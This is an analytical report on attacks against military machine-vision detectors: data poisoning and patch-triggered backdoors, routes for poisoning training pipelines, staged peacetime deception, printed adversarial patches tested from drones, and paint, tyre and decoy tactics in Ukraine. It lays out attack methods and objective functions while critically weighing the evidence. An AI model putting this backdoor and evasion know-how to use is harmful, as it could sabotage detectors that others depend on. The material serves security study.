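In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested data poisoning on a detector for military vehicles. They collected 1,456 online photographs of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. Using a version of BadDet, an attack other researchers had published in 2022, they pasted a small coloured patch into some of the training pictures and relabelled the objects in them as military trucks. If the backdoor worked, the trained detector would label any vehicle a military truck whenever the patch was in the picture.

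The table shows results for YOLOv10, a recent YOLO model, across nine patch sizes. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is measured on clean pictures.

| Share of training images poisoned | Attack success | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95% |
| 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

With 20% of this collection poisoned, fewer than 300 pictures, the attack failed at least nine times out of ten. Roughly the same number of poisoned documents worked on every language model in the other study. At 40%, the attack worked up to half the time, but by then the detector was so poor on clean images that a developer who tested it properly would notice.

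Even the successful attacks may not have been true backdoors, because in many cases the detectors mistook clean pictures for trucks at least as often as patched ones. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the wrong labels seem to have done more damage than the patch. They also found no consistent effect of patch size, so an attacker would need a lot of trial and error. BadDet, the attack on which they modelled theirs, had done better on civilian pictures. With 30% of the data poisoned, it succeeded 49% and 76% of the time on two public collections against the older YOLOv3 detector, compared with at most 29% on the military vehicles.

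This is the most relevant experiment for a military developer, but it has serious limits, as the team acknowledges. The dataset was small and mostly showed vehicles from the ground rather than the air. The patches were digital in both training and testing, so the team didn't test whether a printed one would work. The attack also covered all the vehicle types at once, and an attack on one rare type, as in the launcher example, might need far fewer pictures.

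Newer attacks try to fix some of these weaknesses. *BadDet+* (2026) criticises earlier detector backdoors for being tested only with the trigger in a fixed position, and reports a method that works more reliably under realistic conditions. *Mirage* (2026) describes a clean-label backdoor for lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The attacker adds a limited number of correctly labelled examples in which an object has a patch on it, and needs no control over the training. Mounting the patch on a real object is then meant to make the detector report the type the attacker chose. Liezenga and colleagues had warned that attacks on detectors would become much more dangerous if they worked with correct labels and fewer altered pictures.

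Research on poisoned overhead imagery is harder to find, and the clearest recent example concerns radar. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) examines federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their images. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's numbers. This might appeal to allies with secret imagery, but they couldn't inspect one another's images for poisoning.

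The tampering is harder to see in radar images because they are full of speckle, a random grain caused by echoes interfering with each other. The paper models pixel brightness with a gamma distribution of mean μ and shape L. Its standard deviation is μ/√L, so at L = 4 even a uniform field varies by about half its mean brightness from pixel to pixel. Speckle multiplies the signal instead of adding to it, so it also distorts the trigger. An analyst looking for a small planted change has no clean background to compare it with.

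### Routes into a military pipeline

Few armies can avoid public data. Liezenga and colleagues write that building military detectors without open datasets or pretrained models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. Many large public collections don't store their pictures in one place, so developers download them from many separate web servers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which sums up a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes a weakness in this arrangement that researchers presented in 2023. If the owner of one of the web domains lets it expire, an attacker can buy it and replace the pictures, and later downloads will contain the replacements.

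An attacker using this route chooses the images but cannot control who trains on them. Samuel White, a legal scholar, points out in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that poisoned data rarely stays inside one military system, because civilian and military developers reuse the same collections. The attacker's own developers might also download the poisoned images.

Armies also buy commercial data and mix it with their own. *The Data Is the Target*, from Homeland Security News Wire, reports that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to signals intelligence and open-source data led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article presents this as a danger of combining sources, not as sabotage. An opponent who planted data in one of those sources could cause the same kind of mistake, even if the army's own sensors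 and networks were secure.

An outsourced labeller usually can't add pictures, but can mark a launcher as a truck, and a few dozen such errors in a rare class would look like carelessness. Souly and colleagues note that language-model developers often use outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, although researchers know less about how practical this would be. Employees have more access than contractors. Reese and colleagues cite a Chinese news report that an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, sabotaged the training of its models. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes covertly poisoning rivals' systems. He considers a compromised engineer the hardest and riskiest route, but also the one most likely to succeed.

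A pretrained model can already contain a backdoor. This route suits attacks such as *AnywhereDoor* (2025), in which the attacker takes part in the training and can later choose among many errors, while the detector performs normally on clean pictures. An army that downloads such a model never sees the poisoned images. Reese and colleagues describe researchers who tried to trick users into downloading a tampered model by giving it a name similar to that of a trusted one, and others who found security holes that would have let an intruder modify models on Hugging Face, a widely used model-sharing site. The army's own training may weaken a backdoor, as clean text did in the language-model study, but the army can't rely on it to remove one, because complete removal is, according to Reese and colleagues, an unsolved problem.

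Data poisoning may be hardest to prevent when developers retrain on battlefield footage, because the enemy appears in that footage. The Fourth Law, for instance, trained its drone's detector on combat video. If a decoy launcher fools the person labelling such a video, it enters the training data as a real launcher, and the next version of the detector learns to look for features that real launchers and decoys share. The enemy can do this without touching a computer, but it has little control over the result because it can't choose which clips the developer keeps or be sure that the labeller will be fooled.

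Civilian spam filters have faced similar pressure. Reese and colleagues report that spammers gradually distorted what Gmail's classifier treated as unwanted mail by adapting their messages to it. But spammers can send millions of messages and see which ones get through, while an army gets much slower and less certain feedback from its decoys.

### Staged behaviour in peacetime

A force that expects to be watched can start poisoning an opponent's training data years before a war. In a 2022 article for the Modern War Institute, the US Army researchers Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell imagine a country that paints red stars on its armoured vehicles wherever it suspects that someone is photographing them. An opponent trains a detector on those pictures, and the detector learns to associate red stars with armoured vehicles. When war starts, the country removes the stars so that the detector will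 miss its vehicles. It could also paint stars on civilian vehicles to make the detector report them as military.

All the pictures and labels in this scheme are genuine and correct, so a check for forged files or wrong labels would find nothing. Liezenga and colleagues describe a related scheme in which an adversary attaches patches to vehicles or buildings that it expects the other side to record. The adversary would later display the patches to trigger the model's error, whereas with the red star it would cause the error by removing the star.

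The paper compares its scheme to the phantom army that the Allies invented in 1944 to mislead German analysts about where they would invade France. A detector may be harder to mislead than the comparison implies. Learning the red star would lower the training loss, but so would learning the shape of the hull and turret, and a network can learn both, as Shaya's radar networks did with vehicles and the ground around them. Removing the stars would then reduce the detector's confidence, perhaps below its threshold for some views, but would not hide every tank. The deception would work best on a new vehicle that the opponent had seen only in staged settings. For an older type, pictures from exports, captured examples or previous wars would show tanks without the star, breaking the correlation between the two.

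Staging is also difficult for the force that does it. Its units have to keep up the false pattern even on days when they are unaware of a satellite or drone observing them, and they may never learn whether the opponent trained on the resulting data.

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) reports that the People's Liberation Army lists "counter-data operations" among its methods against enemy AI. These include slipping corrupted examples into an opponent's data and using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle resemble another on radar, heat sensors and cameras. The report is evidence that the army intends to use these methods and has trained to disguise vehicles, but it doesn't show that anyone has succeeded in poisoning a foreign detector.

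### Has it happened to a weapon?

No government or manufacturer appears to have publicly confirmed a poisoning attack against a fielded weapon. In January 2026 Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". Most publicly known attempts to poison models were academic demonstrations or fairly simple attacks. When the programme's researchers ran their detection methods on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

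Six months later INSS, an Israeli security think tank, illustrated the danger with four cases, none involving a weapon: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted in 2016; changes to Wikipedia and the public image collection LAION; a Russian-linked network that spreads propaganda where language models may pick it up; and a medical model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) that same month argued that the threat is real and defenses against it are underfunded, but said it was unclear whether the Pentagon had already encountered it in its own systems.

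Some older claims of real attacks confuse poisoning with evasion. The real-world examples of poisoning in a 2022 U.S. Naval Institute article included a model that mistook a turtle for a rifle and a Tesla that researchers steered towards oncoming traffic. Nobody had tampered with the training data in either case.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no attacks have taken place. An army that found a backdoor would have good reasons to keep quiet, and the army that planted it would have even stronger reasons. The damage may also look like an ordinary fault. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural Trojans" without any attacker, by learning shortcuts such as recognizing cows by the grass behind them. An investigator who found that a detector ignored launchers covered with nets might be unable to tell whether someone had planted the error or the model had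 learned it from untampered data.

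## Can printed patterns hide a vehicle from an airborne detector?

An opponent who can't reach the training data can still attack the finished model by changing what appears in front of its camera. The best-studied method is an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern computed to make a detector make mistakes. On a computer, such patches can bring a detector's score close to zero. Outdoors, researchers have used them to lower a detector's confidence in cars 40 to 60 metres below the camera, but they knew everything about the model and had photographed the site in advance. RAND's printed patches failed to hide a Jeep from a drone.

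### How an attacker computes a pattern

Changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a confidence score. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, an attacker can move every pixel by 0.02, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction lowers the total. This lowers the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, so a truck with a total of 2 drops to 0, and its confidence score falls from 0.88 to 0.50. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, shifting the total by only about 0.02.

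The gradient shows which way to change each pixel. In a real network these directions change as the image changes, so the attacker takes a small step, recalculates the gradient and repeats this many times.

With a patch, the attacker changes only the pixels inside it but lets them change by any amount. For their attack on a car detector, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, looked for the pattern with the lowest weighted sum of

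highest objectness score + penalty for unprintable colours + penalty for abrupt colour changes.

Objectness is a score for whether a box contains any object. If the highest score in the image falls below the detector's threshold, the detector reports nothing.

### From the screen to a roof

A printed patch looks different in every frame because the camera moves and the light changes. Attackers prepare for this with a method called expectation over transformation. While computing the pattern, they paste it into many images at random sizes, angles and brightness levels, and keep the changes to it that work best on average.

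Distance is hard to overcome this way because it destroys detail. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, express the loss as

n = N × g / s,

where N is the number of small squares across the pattern, s is its width, g is the width of ground that one camera pixel covers, and n is the number of squares that fall within one pixel. For a pattern 256 squares and 2 metres wide, with 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, n is about 7. The camera therefore blends about 50 squares into a single colour, and the whole pattern is only 36 pixels wide.

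Viewing angle also compresses the pattern. A flat roof seen from 60° off the vertical appears half as deep as it does from directly above. Printers limit the pattern's colours as well. When Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the result was about 46% less colourful than the original. But restricting the computation to colours the printer could produce had mixed effects on the attack, strengthening it against three of six segmentation models, which outline objects, and weakening it against two of four detectors.

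Having to work in many different views may weaken a pattern more than the limits of printing do. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each of 24 test images, with no printing limits. These patterns made a segmentation model lose 47% of the vehicle pixels outside the patch. A single pattern meant for all vehicles and views made it lose only 6.5%. Pictures of a patch hiding a whole vehicle may therefore show a pattern made for that one picture, which would be of little use to a truck driver who doesn't know where the drone will be.

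### RAND's Jeep

RAND used its drone test with the Jeep mainly to evaluate patches. The team filmed 22 videos on a desert property in California, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed patches up to 4 feet square to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They had computed these patches with full access to the detectors.

The team first pasted the patterns into the images of each detector's own collection. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, give the mean average precision, here on a scale from 0 to 1, for the larger of two patch sizes:

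| Detector's specialised training images | No patch | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, 60 object types | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Cars photographed from aircraft | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| A Humvee photographed from a drone | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

These near-zero scores do not mean that the patch hid every vehicle. The satellite detector barely worked before the attack. For the Humvee detector, recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. That measure counts low-confidence boxes, so some of those detections might have fallen below a weapon's confidence threshold. Even so, much of the collapse in precision came from false boxes in and around the patch.

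False boxes could waste the time of an analyst searching a large area, but they would do little to protect a vehicle under attack. Hartnett and colleagues point out that this type of patch makes no practical sense on the vehicle it is meant to hide, because it replaces one detection with several in the same place. A strike drone steering towards a false box on the Jeep's roof would still hit the Jeep.

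Outdoors, the patches did much less. According to Zhang and colleagues, they disrupted the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), when the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. In their sample images from 100 feet, the detectors split the Jeep into two objects. Hartnett and colleagues, describing the same test, report that they could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. The two accounts are compatible, since a detector that reports one Jeep as two objects has made a mistake but still detected the Jeep.

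The printed patch most likely failed because it was too small. At the scale of the satellite images, the smaller digital patch would have covered a square 48 metres wide, about 40 times the width of the printed one. In digital tests, shrinking a patch to about 90% of its size removed its effect. Printing alone didn't ruin the patterns, since the detector still drew many false boxes on close-up phone pictures of the printed sheets.

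The team made limited use of the methods that prepare a patch for real conditions. When computing the patterns, they varied the size for only one, which did no better, and never varied the angle or brightness. They also tried only one type of attack. The test is therefore good evidence that a pattern that works on screen can fail when printed, but weaker evidence that a pattern would fail if an army spent months preparing it.

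### On the roof or around the car

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patches on a car's roof with strips on the ground around the car. Their main on-screen measure, the average objectness reduction rate, is the average percentage by which a patch lowers the detector's objectness score for a car, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.18 is an 80% reduction. Without a patch, their detector had a mean average precision of 56 out of 100.

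| Position of the pattern | Score reduction, computed | Score reduction, random | Precision, computed | Precision, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 73% | 29% | 6 | 20 |
| Strips on three sides | 86% | 21% | 7 | 27 |
| Strips on two sides | 67% | 16% | 11 | 40 |

Strips on three sides of the car reduced the detector's score most on screen, but the roof patch worked better outdoors. The outdoor tests used the objectness score ratio, which is a car's average score in frames with the patch divided by its average in frames without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. On a side street, the ratio was 0.20–0.34 for roof patches and 0.43 and 0.75 for the strips. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint make the strips less effective, while a roof patch moves with the car.

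Woo and Lee took these outdoor measurements from the 2021 study by Du and colleagues, who had already noticed the reversal. Du's team put poster-sized patches on the roofs of three cars and filmed them from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. In the drone footage of the car park, the ratios for the three cars were 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75. If a car normally scores 0.90, a ratio of 0.21 would lower its score to 0.19, and most detectors would discard the detection. A ratio of 0.75 would lower it only to 0.68, still above a common threshold of 0.50.

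Some of the outdoor effect may not come from the computed pattern. Neither study reports an outdoor test with a plain poster. On screen, random patterns on car roofs in the car park lowered scores by an average of 51%, at least as much as the computed patches did outdoors on two of the three cars. Woo and Lee's precision figures seem to show the same problem, since a random pattern on the roof accounts for most of the fall from 56 to 6. Measured by precision, the roof patch is also slightly more effective than the strips on screen, so the reversal depends partly on the choice of measure.

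The conclusion about weather also depends on the choice of measure. Both studies conclude that simulating rain, snow and fog while computing a patch does not improve it, because patches computed without simulated weather lowered scores more. In Woo and Lee's results, however, the patches computed with simulated weather lowered precision slightly more in every position.

The attacker had unusual advantages in these tests. Du and colleagues knew all the details of the detector and computed each pattern from hundreds of photographs of the same street or car park, taken from about the same height. The detector was YOLOv3, a 2018 model that was already old when Woo and Lee used it. The roof patches are good evidence that a printed pattern can affect a detector from the air, but an army would rarely know this much about a drone overhead.

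### Against a plain object of the same size

Shrestha and colleagues supplied the missing comparison by testing every computed pattern against an ordinary cargo marking of the same size. They built a simulated city with ten vehicles, computed a 2-metre pattern using seven of them, and tested it on the other three in 2,534 images. They counted an attack as successful if the detector found the vehicle without the pattern but missed it with the pattern.

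On the four detectors, the computed patterns succeeded in 3–7% of cases and the plain marking in 1–5%. The computed pattern never added more than 2.6 percentage points over the plain marking, even on the detector to which the attacker had full access. Most published success rates for detectors were measured without such a control, so they may largely reflect the effect of putting any large object on a roof.

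Segmentation models were easier to fool. One missed the vehicle in 13% of cases with the computed pattern and in 0.1% with the plain marking. For views from almost directly overhead, the success rate against this model fell with altitude, from 69% at 19–30 metres to 18% at 30–40 metres and 4% above 50 metres. The rate fell to zero when the camera was more than 60° off the vertical.

These rates probably understate what an attacker with fewer constraints could achieve. The team required the pattern to use printable colours and stay close to the cargo marking. In a separate test with a smaller patch, all such constraints together cut success against the same segmentation model from 4.2% to 0.1%. An army willing to let its trucks look unusual could drop some of these constraints.

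The team then printed the pattern, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from proportionally shorter distances. Of 24 pairs of pictures with and without the pattern, 21 corresponded to altitudes covered by the simulation. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 without the pattern and in all 21 with it. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

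1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133.

An attack with a true success rate of 13.3% would fail 21 times in a row only 5% of the time. The simulated success rate for overhead views was 12.1%, and an attack with that rate would fail 21 times in a row about 7% of the time. The physical test therefore doesn't contradict the simulation, as the team acknowledges.

Even the 13.3% limit is probably too low, because the formula assumes 21 independent trials. The pictures came from only seven camera positions, each used under different lighting. If pictures from the same position always gave the same result, there would be only seven independent trials, and the limit would rise to about 35%. The only success in the session came in a picture that the team had to exclude because it corresponded to an altitude below the simulated range. Shrestha and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a limit for full-sized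 vehicles outdoors.

### One failure every 3.3 seconds

A patch on a moving vehicle has to work in frame after frame of video. Zhang and colleagues assume, in the attacker's favour, that it succeeds in 99% of them. At 30 frames a second, the detector still finds the vehicle in 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 frames a second, or once every 3.3 seconds on average. They consider that enough for well-designed software to track the vehicle. (A cheap onboard computer that processed only five frames a second would find it about once every 20 seconds.)

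The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. If they are, the chance of staying hidden for t seconds is 0.99^(30t), which is 74% for one second and 5% for ten. But two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the vehicle from nearly the same angle and in nearly the same light, so a patch that works in one will usually work in the next. In Du and colleagues' outdoor videos, success depended heavily on which car carried the patch, which also suggests that failures are not spread evenly across frames.

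At the other extreme, the light and angle would determine whether the detector finds the vehicle for a drone's whole pass. The vehicle would then stay hidden on 99 passes out of 100, however long they last, and the detector would find it in every frame of the remaining pass. Real videos fall somewhere between these extremes, so a patch that works 99% of the time could hide a vehicle for much longer than 3.3 seconds.

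How much this helps the attacker depends on the tracker. To reduce false alarms, a tracker may require several detections in a row before it reports an object. If it required three, and frames were independent, it would take about nine hours on average to report a vehicle with a 99% effective patch. When failures come in runs, detections do too, and three in a row take only a tenth of a second. RAND's assumption of independence therefore favours the defender if one detection is enough, but can favour the attacker if the tracker needs several.

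Even frequent detections may not produce a usable track. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. A patch that only made a detector switch between "truck" and "building" could similarly disrupt a badly designed tracker.

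### Is the threat overstated?

Hartnett and colleagues suggest that a patch is worth the effort only if it hides a vehicle about as well as a camouflage net, which needs no knowledge of the enemy's model. As a civilian example, they note that someone could design a sticker for a stop sign to fool a car's detector, but could also put a bag over the sign. They didn't test patches against camouflage. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that researchers had picked their best examples.

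The defender has other advantages, since software can check each image at several scales and a printed pattern does nothing to radar. Zhang and colleagues estimate that hiding something from distant surveillance aircraft could take a patch the size of a football field, which rules out moving vehicles. (Improvised paint schemes, which soldiers apply without computing anything, are a different matter.)

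The football-field estimate is much less relevant to small drones, which come far closer than a surveillance aircraft 250 kilometres away. However, a low-flying drone often sees a vehicle from the side, where a roof patch is hard to see. A short-range pattern also has little time to work. RAND's patches had some effect at 30 metres, and a drone flying at 25 metres a second covers that distance in 1.2 seconds. A pilot using a system like the Lupynis could have selected the target hundreds of metres earlier, because a person can still see the vehicle on video despite the patch. Patches are more promising against drones that search for targets without an operator.

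Attack methods have also improved since RAND's test. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that patterns placed around a target, without covering it, worked outdoors and transferred well between aerial detectors. That is more encouraging for an attacker than the 2021 street test, in which the strips had a weak effect. *R-PGA* (2026) computes vehicle camouflage on three-dimensional models with adjustable lighting, which should help the camouflage work across different angles and shadows. But *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) still lists changes in light and viewing angle among the weaknesses of existing attacks.

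An attacker may also need the detector to miss the vehicle only briefly. A truck that crosses a gap between two woods might be in view for two seconds, or 60 frames. With a 99% effective patch, the truck would cross unseen 55% of the time if the frames were independent, and 99% of the time if the patch either worked or failed for the whole crossing. A short crossing helps the attacker only if the patch already works well. At 6.8%, the highest success rate that Shrestha and colleagues measured against any detector, the drone would find the truck on at least 93 crossings out of 100.

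## How have camouflage and decoys worked against machine vision in war?

Since 2023, the armies fighting in Ukraine have tried to mislead recognition software with white paint, old tyres and painted or inflatable decoys, none of which requires computing a pattern. No one has published measurements of how often the paint or tyres made a weapon miss. The evidence that decoys draw fire is better, but most of them fooled people rather than software.

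### The striped trucks of 2026

The paint appeared soon after Hornet drones became a new threat to Russian supply lines. Footage published on 13 April 2026 showed a Hornet with automated targeting hitting Russian military trucks, according to Khomenko's *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own*. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* reports that Hornets strike 30 to 180 kilometres behind the front and that their developers trained the software on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May.

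In late May, photographs of trucks in high-contrast paint began to circulate on Telegram. One Russian military blogger said the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet drone, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana. Some trucks had fairly straight zebra stripes and others had leaf-like swirls, and both patterns extended over the wheels and tyres.

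Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, described both patterns on 1 June, within days of the first pictures, so different units may have painted their trucks differently. RFE/RL instead took the swirls as a possible sign that Russia was already changing its pattern. Brave1, the Ukrainian defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but would not give specifics.

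### Why ordinary paint might be enough

Stripes painted on a truck cover cues that a detector may rely on, such as plain green paint, and add strong edges where there are normally none. The painter doesn't need to know anything about the detector, because almost any drastic change makes the truck look less like the detector's training images. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, described this effect to RFE/RL as pushing vehicles out of distribution.

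To hide a truck, paint only has to lower the drone's confidence score for the truck below the detection threshold. Paint also avoids some weaknesses of computed patches. It covers the sides as well as the roof, and broad stripes remain visible at distances where a finely detailed pattern blurs.

But the painter can't choose the direction of the error. A computed pattern is designed to lower the detector's score, whereas stripes might lower it a lot, a little or not at all. RAND's detectors usually found the Jeep even though they had no category for it, and a striped truck still has its outline, its shadow and its position on a road. In another comment quoted in Modern Ghana, a Russian blogger said the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms, though this could only be confirmed in combat.

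Stripes make a truck easier for a person to find because they stand out against fields and roads, and people can recognise a truck in any colour. Newdick therefore thinks the scheme is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the vehicle, even through a sensor. Whether someone sees it depends on how operators use the Hornet. A pilot watching one video feed would probably notice a striped truck without help, but RFE/RL says the Hornet could allow one operator to supervise several drones. That operator would have to rely more on the software to flag targets and might never look at the right feed.

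Thermal cameras largely avoid the problem because they record infrared radiation from warm surfaces, such as an engine, while the stripes mainly change how much visible light the truck reflects. Branka Marijan, of the Canadian research institute Project Ploughshares, said in Modern Ghana that Ukrainian drones reportedly use both kinds of camera, and that the paint would offer very little protection against a drone relying on heat. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, was more cautious, because the paint might reduce the heat signature or come with thermal camouflage. Stripes could still show up on infrared cameras that work at shorter wavelengths, which depend more on reflected light.

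### What anyone has actually seen

Photographs show that the paint exists, and Russian bloggers have stated its purpose. Experts have only inferred from how detectors work that it lowers detection rates.

Ukrainian denials don't provide measurements either. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, said that his forces would hit "zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and a hit on a striped truck would be weak evidence about the software if a person had picked the target. The 130 strikes in May can't show whether the stripes work, because nearly all of that month came before the first photographs.

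A proper test would compare painted and unpainted trucks on the same roads, counting how many journeys each group made and how often drones found them. In 1918, the British Admiralty made a similar comparison for ships in "dazzle" paint, the model for the Russian scheme. According to Fast Company (2026), submarines attacked painted ships on 1.47% of sailings and unpainted ones on 1.12%, but of the ships hit by torpedoes, 43% of the painted ones sank, compared with 54% of the unpainted ones. The Admiralty still couldn't show clearly whether the paint saved ships. For the trucks, nobody has published the number of painted vehicles or the number of journeys they made.

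### Tyres on bombers

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. Satellite pictures from August 2023 show a Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tyres laid over its wings and the top of its fuselage. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argued that the tyres were probably meant to confuse weapons that compare sensor images with a stored library. Ukraine had recently acquired cruise missiles with infrared seekers of this type. Some observers thought the tyres were instead extra armour against drones.

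Such a seeker may not be a trained detector, but it can be defeated in much the same way, because the match fails if the aircraft no longer resembles the reference. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that tyres could also break up the aircraft's infrared signature, so they may do more than paint.

In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, said at a public discussion that with tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone reported this as US confirmation of Russia's purpose. The transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), supports a weaker conclusion, because Moore called this a "classic unclassified example", did not mention Russia and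 gave no test results. The remark is good evidence that a senior official considered the weakness real in computer vision generally, but it does not show that tyres protected any bombers.

Developers can also get training images without waiting for battlefield footage. Reports suggest that Ukraine used old Russian aircraft in museums as training data for the drones that struck Russian air bases in June 2025, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). A developer with access to a museum bomber could also put tyres on it to get training images of that camouflage.

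### Decoys cause the opposite error

Paint and tyres are meant to keep a vision system from recognising a real target, while a decoy is meant to make it detect a false one so that the enemy wastes a weapon. Russia has painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2 beside the real ones. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist, inferred in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields* that such pictures were probably meant to draw off attack drones with simple cameras that recognise aircraft shapes.

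Ukraine has made decoys on a larger scale. The steel company Metinvest said in August 2023 that it had produced more than 250 imitation radars and howitzers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024). Ukrainian forces also moved imitation HIMARS rocket launchers around to find Russian spotters, who gave themselves away by reporting the decoys. UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* points out that even a suspected decoy takes up the operator's time, because the operator has to decide whether it is real.

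Decoys may also explain some implausible Russian claims, though exaggeration would explain them equally well. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* reports that Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot air defence systems by May 2025 and up to five more later that year, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using them.

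In most of these cases, the decoy had to convince a spotter or a drone operator. Software might be easier to fool, since Russia's target recognition reportedly produces many false positives even without decoys. But a system that combines several sensors could be harder to fool. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, warned in 2024 that advanced algorithms would immediately discount a plain inflatable F-35. A good decoy, he said, would have to imitate an aircraft's signature and daily activity as well as its shape.

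### When does a decoy pay for itself?

A simple measure is the value of the munitions a decoy absorbs divided by what it cost:

R = h × M / D,

where h is the number of munitions that hit it before it is beyond repair, M is the price of each munition and D is the price of the decoy. Above 1, the attacker has spent more than the defender.

BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* reports that volunteers make plywood copies of the M777 howitzer for $500–600 and that Russia often attacks them with Lancet drones costing about $35,000. The other prices below come from an October 2026 article in War on the Rocks and date from different years. The $400 price for a first-person view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by video, excludes its explosive. Each row assumes that one munition destroys one decoy.

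| Decoy | Munition | R |
|---|---|---|
| Plywood howitzer, $600 | Lancet, $35,000 | 58 |
| Plywood howitzer, $600 | FPV drone, $400 | 0.67 |
| Inflatable armoured vehicle, $10,000 | Javelin missile, $216,717 | 22 |
| Inflatable armoured vehicle, $10,000 | FPV drone, $400 | 0.04 |

One plywood howitzer, nicknamed Tolya, survived at least 14 Lancet hits, according to its maker. If so, the drones that hit it cost about $490,000 in total, more than 800 times the decoy's price, not counting repairs. Against cheaper FPV drones, the same howitzer would have to survive one hit and take a second before the drones cost more than it did. The inflatable vehicle would have to take 25 FPV hits before the cost of the drones matched its price.

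Cheap drones have therefore removed much of the cost advantage that decoys had on the ground. An operator with plenty of $400 drones can afford to hit anything that looks like a howitzer. But R leaves out the main benefit of decoys: a drone used on a plywood gun doesn't hit a real one. Ukraine's long-range strike drones cost about $200,000 each, and CEPA, a US think tank, reports that their crews launch decoys costing as little as a few thousand dollars to help the drones get past Russian air defences. Such a decoy can be worth its price even if Russia shoots it down with something cheaper.

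### Deceiving the whole chain

The War on the Rocks article argues that armies should aim deception at the enemy's whole automated chain of sensing, classifying and deciding, including its speed, and not just at the enemy commander. Real units would move among many false signals, and deceptions at every level, from a section to a corps, would be consistent with one another.

According to *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), American doctrine normally treats the enemy's sensors as a means of getting false information to a decision maker, who is the real target of the deception. The distinction between sensor and decision maker largely disappears with a drone like the Molniya at Zaporizhzhia, whose software is believed to have picked the final target. If no commander reviews that choice, the deception only has to mislead the detector.

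The author's evidence comes from deceiving people, not machines. In January 2025 the author made a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk, pretending to be in a trench that Ukraine might have lost. Two Russian soldiers came out to check the trench, revealing that Russian forces held it. The author calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". The author also founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, and so has a commercial interest in the argument.

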